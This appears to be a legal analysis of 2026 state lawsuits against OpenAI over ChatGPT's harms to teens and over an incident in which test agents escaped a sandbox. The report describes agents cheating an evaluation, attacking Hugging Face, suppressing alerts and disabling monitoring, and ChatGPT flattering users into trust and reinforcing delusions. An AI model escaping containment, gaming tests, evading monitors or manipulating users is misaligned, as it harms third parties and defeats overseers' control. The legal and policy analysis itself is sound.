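Florida also sued the OpenAI Foundation, arguing that it governs the whole organization and sets its safety policies. The Foundation could cite Bret Taylor's testimony that it is a grantmaking organization. If the Foundation lost, it would have to pay any penalty from the charitable assets that the attorneys general of California and Delaware are supposed to protect.

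### The June subpoena

The multistate subpoena was part of an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users. ABC News reported that the subpoena came from "several states" and that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively".

In October, Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) gave a much larger number, mentioning "42 states led by New York" investigating product safety and privacy. The figure is plausible because 42 attorneys general had signed the December 2025 letter to AI companies. But New York did not lead that letter, and the Associated Press could not confirm any details in June. Platformer's article also says 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, so it may have confused the two figures. If the figure is right, roughly 30 or more states were investigating OpenAI in early December without having sued it.

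### The eight suits of 14 October

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All are Republicans except Arizona's. According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Reuters called this the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company. Because the suits are separate, OpenAI cannot defeat them all with one ruling, but eight judges may reach different conclusions about similar facts.

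The states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that users would trust it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Arkansas and Montana also accuse the company of unlawfully collecting young people's data.

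All eight rely mainly on consumer protection statutes and also allege a public nuisance. Platformer points out that these are not primarily product liability suits, so they depend less than Florida's on whether a chatbot is a product.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas's 73-page complaint also seeks an order that would halt OpenAI's tests of its most advanced models until outside monitors verified the company's safeguards. A second order would forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI first showed that their behavior would fit human values.

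Press accounts disagree about how many of the other states want the second order. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes it to "some of the legal demands", while Stanciuc attributes it to the states as a group. They also differ on what the order would require. Xinhua reported that OpenAI would have to demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, which it might try to do with test results. Reuters reported that OpenAI could not develop such models "unless it can ensure" their alignment. No developer can currently guarantee that, so the order Reuters described would amount to a ban.

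Florida had already gone beyond its original complaint. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court to bar OpenAI, while the case is pending, from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

### Could consumer law stop a self-improving model?

A consumer protection statute is a weak basis for such an order. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge would most naturally order it to stop making the misleading claim and to warn users of the risks. Florida's statute applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. A company that trains a self-improving model in its own data center has not yet done any of these things with the model.

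The states could reply that OpenAI tells customers it develops AI safely, and that a judge should make it live up to that claim. But OpenAI could also comply by dropping the claim. Judges can sometimes forbid conduct related to a violation to keep a company from repeating it in another form, but it would be hard to argue that research on self-improving models is another form of misleading parents about a chatbot.

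Public nuisance law fits the request better because it does not require a sale or a false statement. Idaho's complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, describes "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which would endanger everyone, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

The wording would be a problem under either law. A company can be held in contempt for disobeying an injunction, so the injunction has to make clear what is forbidden. A judge would have to decide whether a model that writes code for its successor is "self-improving" and who determines whether its values are good enough. Arkansas's request for outside monitors is more workable, because a judge could list the safeguards they should check. OpenAI could also agree to either condition in a settlement, even if no judge would have ordered it.

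### What $10,000 per violation could add up to

Florida's statute allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. "Willful" includes cases in which the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends mostly on what counts as one violation. The complaint gives the number of users in Florida only as "millions," so the numbers of violations below are illustrative.

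| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 100 | $1 million |
| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion |

Uthmeier has threatened penalties "in the billions", according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, he would need 100,000 violations for every billion dollars.

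Courts rarely award the maximum possible total. The $10,000 is the most a judge can impose per violation, and the judge can set a much lower amount after considering how serious the conduct was. OpenAI would argue that most users never saw a particular advertisement and came to no harm. The US Constitution also forbids grossly excessive penalties. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson, the judge chose $1,250 per violation. At that rate, 2 million violations would cost $2.5 billion instead of $20 billion.

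Still, the sums can be large. In 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. Platformer reports that a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million. Florida has about ten times as many people as New Mexico, so a penalty in the billions is possible there.

*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI and says the company's lawyers must already be considering bankruptcy. That seems remote for a company that raised $122 billion in March 2026. A bankruptcy filing would generally pause private suits and the collection of penalties, but states could continue their cases to protect public safety. OpenAI might therefore still have to follow court orders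 about its conduct even if it could no longer pay what it owed.

### The settlement with Meta

Meta's settlement of August 2026 is the best evidence of what these suits could achieve. It ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Levy puts the settlement at $18 billion, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts it at $16.7 billion. Platformer writes "up to $18 billion", which suggests that Meta may not have to pay the full amount.

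Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Attorneys general can therefore use consumer protection suits to get binding safety commitments from a very large company, even one that resists until trial and, unlike OpenAI in 2025, does not need their consent to a restructuring. But the settlement concerned children's use of social media, so it is much weaker evidence that such suits could control the risks of an unreleased AI model.

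The measures bind only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, likewise responded to the eight suits by calling for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

The states had sued Meta in 2023, so the case took about three years. At that pace, the October suits against OpenAI would end in 2029. AI products change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. A settlement would need to cover how OpenAI tests and advertises future models, because the ones in the complaints would probably have been retired long before.

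OpenAI might settle sooner, because Meta's experience shows how expensive fighting on can be and because OpenAI still wants to go public. But far fewer states have sued OpenAI than have sued Meta, so it faces less pressure for now.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT already has strong protections for young people and that "no system can be perfect". It says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Even with an average that low, a small number of teenagers can be talking to the chatbot for hours, and this is the group that most worries the states. A judge may decide that fewer new orders are necessary because OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, but the launch does not excuse earlier violations.

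In the private suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also denies being liable for a criminal's use of factual information. A victim's widow disputes the company's free speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Platformer expects OpenAI to use that defense against the states too, and to argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT.

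These arguments matter most for the negligence, product liability and nuisance claims, where the states have to connect ChatGPT to the harm. They are much weaker against the deception claims, because a state can show that OpenAI misled parents without proving that ChatGPT caused a death, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy group EPIC, makes the more general point that no law exempts AI.

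Deception is therefore the states' safest claim, but it leads most directly to more honest advertising and clearer warnings, which OpenAI could provide without making ChatGPT any safer. To get changes to the chatbot itself, the states would probably have to win on unfairness, nuisance or product liability, or negotiate the changes in a settlement.

### Where the cases stand

| Action | Main legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
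|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Consumer protection, product liability, negligence, fraud and nuisance | Back in state court, apparently with no decision on the temporary order |
| Multistate subpoena, June | Investigation of user safety | No public outcome |
| Eight states, 14 October | Consumer protection and nuisance, plus privacy in Arkansas and Montana | Early stages, with no known rulings |
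| Texas, late October | Consumer protection | Early stages, with no known rulings |

Texas also named Altman as a defendant and accused OpenAI of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Florida's request for a temporary order could produce the first ruling on whether a state judge will restrict OpenAI's work on new models. Uthmeier would normally have to show that Florida is likely to win and that waiting for a trial would cause harm that money could not repair. He should find this easier to show for his request to keep minors off ChatGPT, because the complaint describes teenagers already harmed. To restrict work on new models, he would need evidence about systems that no one in Florida has used yet.

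## Whether existing law reaches the testing of dangerous models

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July 2026 incident in which the company's experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The suits over ChatGPT concern a product that people chose to use, whereas Hugging Face was a bystander. The case raises the question of whether general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances cover how a company tests its models before offering them to anyone.

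### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside computers. According to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), which quotes a CNBC report, two models escaped and found the information they were seeking in order to cheat on an evaluation.

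A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so two models were enough for a large attack. California alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days. These figures come from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

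OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, according to the California Department of Justice. The company announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks. The state's lawyers list intrusions into databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. They also allege that a swarm of agents attacked OpenAI itself and gained administrator access to critical systems.

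### How the states responded

Fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI in August. They thought the company might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told it to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also demanded that it stop the kind of testing that had led to a breach until it could show the tests were safe.

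Only the demand to preserve records had much legal force, because a judge can punish a company that destroys evidence when it knows a lawsuit is likely. Among the signers, Alabama reportedly subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and Montana reportedly began an inquiry with other states in September.

California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in early September. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models five days earlier. It ended the pause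 on 1 October, which the subpoena could not prevent.

Delaware followed with its own investigative subpoena, which Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Jennings might have a better case under charity law than under Delaware's relatively weak consumer statute, because she would not have to show that OpenAI had misled a customer.

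Bonta sued two weeks later, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. His suit appears to be the first by a state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

### Deception about how OpenAI tests its models

California's main consumer protection statute is the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and the state can win by proving any one of the three. It also covers misleading advertising.

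Deception is probably Bonta's strongest claim. His lawyers allege that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but left out or removed safeguards that its released models have. They say that in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. According to Headwaters Wire, they also allege that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for.

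A company's statements about what it does out of public view can fall under this law. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public claims about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes were commercial speech, so the constitutional right to free speech did not protect them if they were false or misleading. OpenAI's descriptions of its test environments are similar because they are also factual claims by a company about its own operations.

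As in the Johnson & Johnson case, Bonta has to show only that those descriptions were likely to deceive. OpenAI could reply that few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker tests unreleased models. That argument is more plausible for someone paying $20 a month than for a bank that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computers.

### Danger as a public nuisance

For the nuisance claim, the complaint cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets an authorized public officer act to end a public nuisance. Under another section, a public nuisance must affect "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons". Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

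California has been more receptive to broad nuisance claims than New Jersey or Rhode Island. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. It largely upheld an order that they pay to remove the hazard.

If the judge follows *ConAgra*, it could matter a great deal whether OpenAI ignored the agents' escape or missed it. If an employee saw that agents had escaped and let the tests continue, that would be good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. If nobody noticed, Bonta would have to rely on what the company knew about its models in general. His lawyers allege that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would be some evidence of that knowledge.

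Bonta rejects the idea that the agents themselves were to blame. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The people who create and operate these machines need to accept the responsibility." A model is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so he has to focus on decisions that people at OpenAI made, such as testing models they knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

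### The 80 incidents and the missing details

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Bonta described these incidents as "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", which suggests that each one reached somebody else's computers. But the public does not know how serious most of them were. An agent that opens a website it was supposed to avoid does far less harm than hundreds of agents that attack a company for two days.

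*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the incidents involved access to personal information. Bonta says OpenAI withheld the details his office needed to evaluate the incidents. His lawyers accuse the company of refusing to describe "the full universe of incidents" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged "constructively" with the office and will keep sharing information.

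Bonta could have simply asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. Instead, he sued 47 days after serving it, which gave him the right to demand documents and question witnesses under oath as part of the case. OpenAI can object to particular requests, especially if they would reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Even so, the suit's most useful early result may be a full account of the incidents, which the state could get long before any trial.

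### What the state wants

Bonta wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to change its conduct and an order to end the nuisance. He also wants the company to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. Those profits would be difficult to calculate because testing a model doesn't earn money by itself. The state would probably have to show that OpenAI saved money by neglecting security or sold a model sooner by taking risks in developing it.

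The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total could reach $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting all 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack would raise the maximum to $88 million. The judge could instead count misleading statements, as in the case against Johnson & Johnson. A million misleading statements about OpenAI's tests would raise the maximum to $5 billion.

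### A complaint without the memorandum or SB 53

Neither the title page nor the introduction of Bonta's complaint mentions the California memorandum or SB 53. Press accounts list only unfair competition and public nuisance as his claims. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on a violation of another statute.

SB 53 applies poorly to the July attack because, in most cases, it counts an incident as critical only after serious harm has occurred. The monitoring promise that Bonta cites comes from the Preparedness Framework, not from the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. He is using a general law against deception to enforce a voluntary promise that California's AI safety statute may not cover.

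If he succeeds, any AI company that publishes a safety policy and ignores it could face a similar suit in California. Companies might respond by promising less, but SB 53 limits how far large developers can do so, since it requires them to publish a framework and bars them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The memorandum is also a poor fit because it gives the Safety and Security Committee power to require safeguards but does not specify how OpenAI must contain or monitor a test. A test can therefore go badly wrong without anyone breaching it. To prove a breach, Bonta might have to show that managers bypassed the committee or that directors weighed profits in a safety decision.

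Bonta's lawyers blame a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. If OpenAI's records show that its directors shared those priorities when deciding about testing, Bonta could try to add a claim under the memorandum. For now, he can argue that OpenAI would owe the public the same care even if it had never been a charity or signed the memorandum. Winning on that argument would be more useful against other developers than a ruling about one company's contract.

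California had an AI safety law, SB 53, in force when the attack happened, yet Bonta appears to have built his case mainly on laws written for other problems. The absence of SB 53 from his case supports the argument for stronger statutes. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to extend SB 53 to incidents during training and evaluation, which would give a future attorney general a more direct claim.

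### OpenAI's claim that it is being singled out

Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Other companies have had similar problems. In November, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that suit, cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Another Anthropic model reportedly got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

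These incidents seem less serious than a days-long attack by hundreds of agents. They still support OpenAI's point that no developer can fully control its agents, but that point is not a legal defense. An attorney general can sue one company before others, just as a police officer can stop one speeding driver among many. Bonta's deception claim also depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests, and other companies may have promised less.

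Courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner lost two barges in a storm after failing to equip its tugs with working radios, which would have picked up the weather forecast. Few tugs had radios then, but a federal appeals court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Bonta could make the same argument about monitoring AI agents if he can identify precautions that would have worked.

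Bonta also has a legal advantage over the nonprofits. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the violation. An attorney general does not have to show such a loss and can seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot. The nonprofits' suit could therefore fail for lack of such a loss, which would not affect Bonta's.

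### Victims in California

The best-known victims are outside the state. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and Nvidia, a Californian company, did not buy it until September, after the attack. Other reported targets of AI agents include a digital library at the University of New Mexico and an Australian government health database.

This does not defeat the unfair competition claim, because the statute can cover misconduct in California that harms people elsewhere. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and if its staff set up the tests and ignored the warning signs there, the link to the state is strong. The deception claim is even easier to connect to California, since many Californians pay for OpenAI's products and could have read its assurances.

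The nuisance claim is harder, because Bonta has to show an interference with the public's rights. His lawyers write that people and organizations should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. If California hospitals had to hire security staff because of OpenAI's agents, that cost would be a real injury. But hospitals already defend themselves against human hackers, and it would be hard to tell how much OpenAI had added to their costs. A record of agents entering the systems of several California organizations would be much better evidence, which is one reason the missing incident details matter.

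Bonta can also argue that the danger is continuing. Bot Mutiny reports that he warned at his press conference that agents could hack into the power grid. His lawyers quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Judges are usually reluctant to restrict a business because of what might happen, but they have more reason to act when it has already happened many times. Eighty incidents make another escape seem likely, though not necessarily one that would disrupt the power grid.

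### Experiments as a business practice

OpenAI could argue that section 17200 covers business practices and that research is not one until it leads to a product. The argument would be fairly strong under Florida's definition of "trade or commerce". California's law has no such definition, and the state's courts have read "business act or practice" broadly.

In *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000), for example, the California Supreme Court applied the law to a manufacturer that had failed to pay its workers overtime. The violation took place inside the company, and the victims were not its customers. By the same reasoning, if a company trains models to sell them, testing those models is probably a business practice. This is unlikely to change because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, since the PBC sells products for profit.

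It is harder to show that the experiments were unlawful or unfair. California's computer crime law punishes people who knowingly access a computer without permission, but OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face reported it. It would therefore be difficult to prove that OpenAI's employees knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems.

A practice can be unfair without violating another law, but California courts disagree about how to define unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its benefits. Bonta would have a strong argument under that approach if a cheap precaution, such as better monitoring, could have prevented the attack without losing any of the information the tests were meant to produce.

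### Could a judge set rules for testing?

Some tests are informative only if developers remove a model's safeguards. A released model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testers who want to know whether it could carry one out need a version that does not refuse. If a judge banned all such tests, OpenAI might release a model without knowing how dangerous it was. The halt that the 15 attorneys general asked for in August would have created the same problem if it had lasted.

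A better order would therefore focus on containment and monitoring. A judge could require OpenAI to keep test systems separate from the public internet, have someone watch every high-risk run, and stop a run when the monitoring fails. The judge could also require the company to notify anyone whose computers its agents enter and to report serious incidents to the state within a fixed time. A court-appointed monitor with technical training could check compliance.

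OpenAI could argue that legislators should write such rules. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court declined to decide under the Unfair Competition Law whether nursing homes had enough staff, because the state's health department was better equipped to do so. OpenAI could add that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have created a safety board, and that legislators then let companies write their own frameworks. On this argument, a judge who set detailed testing standards would be imposing rules the state had failed to enact.

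Bonta can fairly point out that California has no agency that decides how to test AI models, so if a judge refused to consider the question, nobody would answer it. The judge also would not have to invent every standard, because OpenAI's own framework called for continuous, robust monitoring and the judge could hold the company to that promise. An order based on that promise would be easier to defend on appeal than one based only on the word "unfair."

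A court order requiring a company to monitor its models could go out of date quickly. Johnson reports that the evaluation group METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company could therefore install the monitor a judge ordered, and its next model could get around it. The judge would need to require regular checks that the monitoring works and be willing to revise the order.

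OpenAI may argue that it has already fixed enough of the problem to make a court order unnecessary. A judge will not normally order a company to stop doing something that it has already stopped and is unlikely to do again. Pusateri said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports about the incident. On the day California sued, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. But OpenAI may not keep a promise made under the pressure of an investigation once the investigation ends, and Bonta can point out that the company had promised careful monitoring before.

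OpenAI and Bonta could also settle on detailed testing rules, and OpenAI has already accepted outside evaluators. It would have to give them enough access to find problems and let the state see what they found. Arkansas, one of the eight states that sued on 14 October, wants to go further and is seeking an order on self-improving models. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that those eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. California's focus on specific containment failures gives a judge something more practical to work with.

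### A dangerous model that never escapes

In the Hugging Face attack in July, an attorney general could identify a victim and compare a record of what the agents did with public promises. Suppose a company trains a model that can design a new virus. The company has poor security but has never made any statements about its security, and nobody has yet stolen or misused the model. The danger could be greater than in the Hugging Face attack, but an attorney general would have a much weaker case.

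| Law | If agents attack another company | If a dangerous model stays in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deception | Strong if the company had promised secure tests | Available only if the company misled the public |
| Ban on unfair practices | The state can point to harm that a precaution would have prevented | The state has a risk to point to, but no injury |
| Public nuisance | Past attacks help to show a continuing danger | The state depends on experts' predictions |
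| SB 53 | Many attacks may not count as critical safety incidents | A large developer must still follow its own framework |
| California memorandum | OpenAI's committee can require new safeguards | The committee can act before any harm occurs |

The nuisance claim would be the attorney general's best chance under older law. Early nuisance cases over gunpowder stored in cities are a fair comparison, because a judge could act before an explosion. But everyone knew that gunpowder could explode, whereas the attorney general would need experts to explain what the model could do and how easily someone might steal it. The company would probably have most of the evidence.

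Waiting for an injury could be disastrous. As the Irreplaceable Education Fund points out, Anthropic told prospective investors in November that the insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. No penalty afterward would repair damage on that scale, so the state has good reason to seek an order before the harm occurs.

An attorney general would also have to learn that the model existed, probably from an employee, because a model kept inside the company has no outside victims to report it.

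## Whether the offices have the staff and technical skill

If an employee reported a dangerous model to an attorney general, someone in the office would have to work out whether the employee was right. Attorneys general have mostly used other skills, such as negotiating over OpenAI's corporate structure and proving in court that other companies deceived people. There is no public example of a state attorney general's office judging for itself whether a frontier model was safe.

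### How many people supervise charities

The best national count of the officials who supervise charities is more than ten years old. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the states in 2013 and 2014 for Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a think tank. They counted about 355 staff in 48 states and other jurisdictions, an average of just over seven each. The total includes accountants, investigators and support staff, some of whom worked for other agencies, such as a secretary of state's office.

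Of the 41 attorneys general's offices counted in the survey, 16 had the equivalent of less than one full-time employee for charity work, and only seven had ten or more. The survey was anonymous, so Delaware's and California's staffing cannot be identified from it. Offices took enforcement action over fundraising abuses more often than over governance problems. An official who mostly handles fundraising cases may know charity law well but have little experience with a $130 billion restructuring.

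The Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* lists work up to 2026 but apparently no second staff count. A 2018 Urban Institute brief used the earlier count to show that an office's staffing level was related to how much enforcement and public outreach it did.

State charity officials write in *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) that state resources for this work have stayed largely static, although more than 300,000 new charities won tax-exempt status between 2020 and 2023. Officials have an interest in bigger budgets, but their account fits the older survey, in which about half of the offices reported the same staff size as in 2008.

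### California's AI program

The California Department of Justice, which Attorney General Rob Bonta runs, is large. The governor proposed $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for it in 2026–27, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026‑27 Budget* (2026). Just over half of the money was for legal services, and the rest was for law enforcement and criminal justice databases.

A failed bill, SB 69, gives a better idea of what building AI expertise would involve. Introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney, it would have made the department set up an AI team, hire or train legal and technical specialists, and report to the legislature every year. McNerney argued that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise to fully understand these powerful technologies", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69* (2025). The committee had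 no opposition to the bill on file.

California's Department of Justice expected to need 28 new positions, less than half of one percent of its staff, at a cost of $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that. The cost included outside consultants to train its staff. The department could not start without new money, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and it went no further, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025). A month later Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which gave Attorney General Bonta's office a frontier AI law to enforce without the team that McNerney had proposed in SB 69.

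By November 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). By February 2026, he was building an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

As of April 2026, the department said it lacked the legal and technical resources to enforce AB 853, a law on disclosing when AI has created or altered images, video or audio, according to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026). The department was asking for money, so it had reason to stress what it lacked. But checking whether a video carries the right label is much easier than judging whether a model could help someone make a virus.

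The governor's budget included four positions for AB 853, only one more than for illegal online gambling. Eichelberger (2026) reported that in May the department also wanted 16 temporary positions for antitrust cases.

| Work | Positions | Cost in the first year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expertise program (SB 69) | 28 | $3.8 million | Bill failed in 2025 |
| Disclosure of AI-generated content (AB 853) | 4 | $1.21 million | Proposed for 2026–27 |
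| Mental health warnings on social media (AB 56) | 2 | $595,000 | Proposed for 2026–27 |
| Illegal online gambling | 3 | $1.07 million | Proposed for 2026–27 |
| Antitrust cases | 16 | $4.1 million | Proposed for 2026–27 |

The California Attorney General's office can find staff for work it considers important enough. Its staff spent 92,212 hours on work related to the federal administration in the year to June 2025, roughly the work of 50 full-time employees. Lawyers assigned to those cases are not available for AI, however, and Attorney General Bonta's AI work covers more than OpenAI. When he served his subpoena on the company in September 2026, he also described monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

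A large win could help pay for more staff. The money for AB 853 would come from California's Unfair Competition Law Fund, which receives part of the penalties the attorney general wins in consumer cases. The legislature has to approve the spending, so a penalty against an AI company would not automatically pay for engineers.

### Corporate deals, deception and model safety

The negotiation with OpenAI is the best evidence that these offices can analyze a complicated transaction. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help her staff with the legal and financial questions.

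The attorneys general do not seem to have had similar advice on AI. The Delaware Department of Justice mentioned no technical adviser when it described its review. Going without one would have been reasonable for a review of shares and voting rights. The 2025 agreements also left judgments about particular models to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee rather than to Jennings and Bonta. But an office without technical staff will find it hard to tell whether the committee is doing its job well.

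Of the skills this oversight requires, the offices have the longest record in proving deception. California's lawyers didn't need to know more about pelvic mesh than Johnson & Johnson's engineers to win their case against the company. Bonta's deception claim against OpenAI is similar. If the company promised continuous monitoring, his lawyers can compare that promise with its logs, and an expert can explain the logs to a judge.

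Judging whether a model is safe is much harder. Someone has to read the developer's test results, notice which tests are missing, and consider whether the model behaved well only because it recognized it was being tested. The December 2025 letter to 13 companies shows that at least some attorney general offices understand how chatbot training can reward flattery. But finding out whether a particular model has a dangerous ability takes experiments, computing power and access to the model.

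California's suit over the Hugging Face attack will require some of this work. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public". If OpenAI disputes that, his experts will have to explain which precautions were necessary and why. They will be reconstructing a past attack, which is easier than predicting a future one.

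### Experts for hire

Under the California memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation must pay for the state's experts only when they review transactions that require 21 days' notice. Bonta's office would have to pay upfront for experts to examine a model's test results, a decision by the Safety and Security Committee or an escape from a test environment. It might recover the cost later by winning a case under charity law, but his November suit relies on other laws.

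Such help is expensive. For investigations under the law on social media warnings, the department expects to need several computer science experts at $500 an hour or more. At $500 an hour, the first-year request of $595,000 would buy fewer than 1,200 hours of expert time and leave nothing for the two new employees.

Without its own experts, an office also depends more on what a company tells it. In paragraph 28 of the memorandum that the California Department of Justice signed, Bonta states that he is "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations. This is partly a legal precaution that helps the state if the information turns out to be false, but the state can use it only if someone discovers the falsehood.

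A state can also hire a private law firm on a contingency fee. The firm takes a share of whatever the state recovers and usually pays the costs of the case in the meantime, including experts. Many states hired firms this way to sue tobacco companies in the 1990s. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), the California Supreme Court allowed local governments to use contingency-fee firms in the lead paint case that later became *People v. ConAgra*, as long as government lawyers kept control of the litigation.

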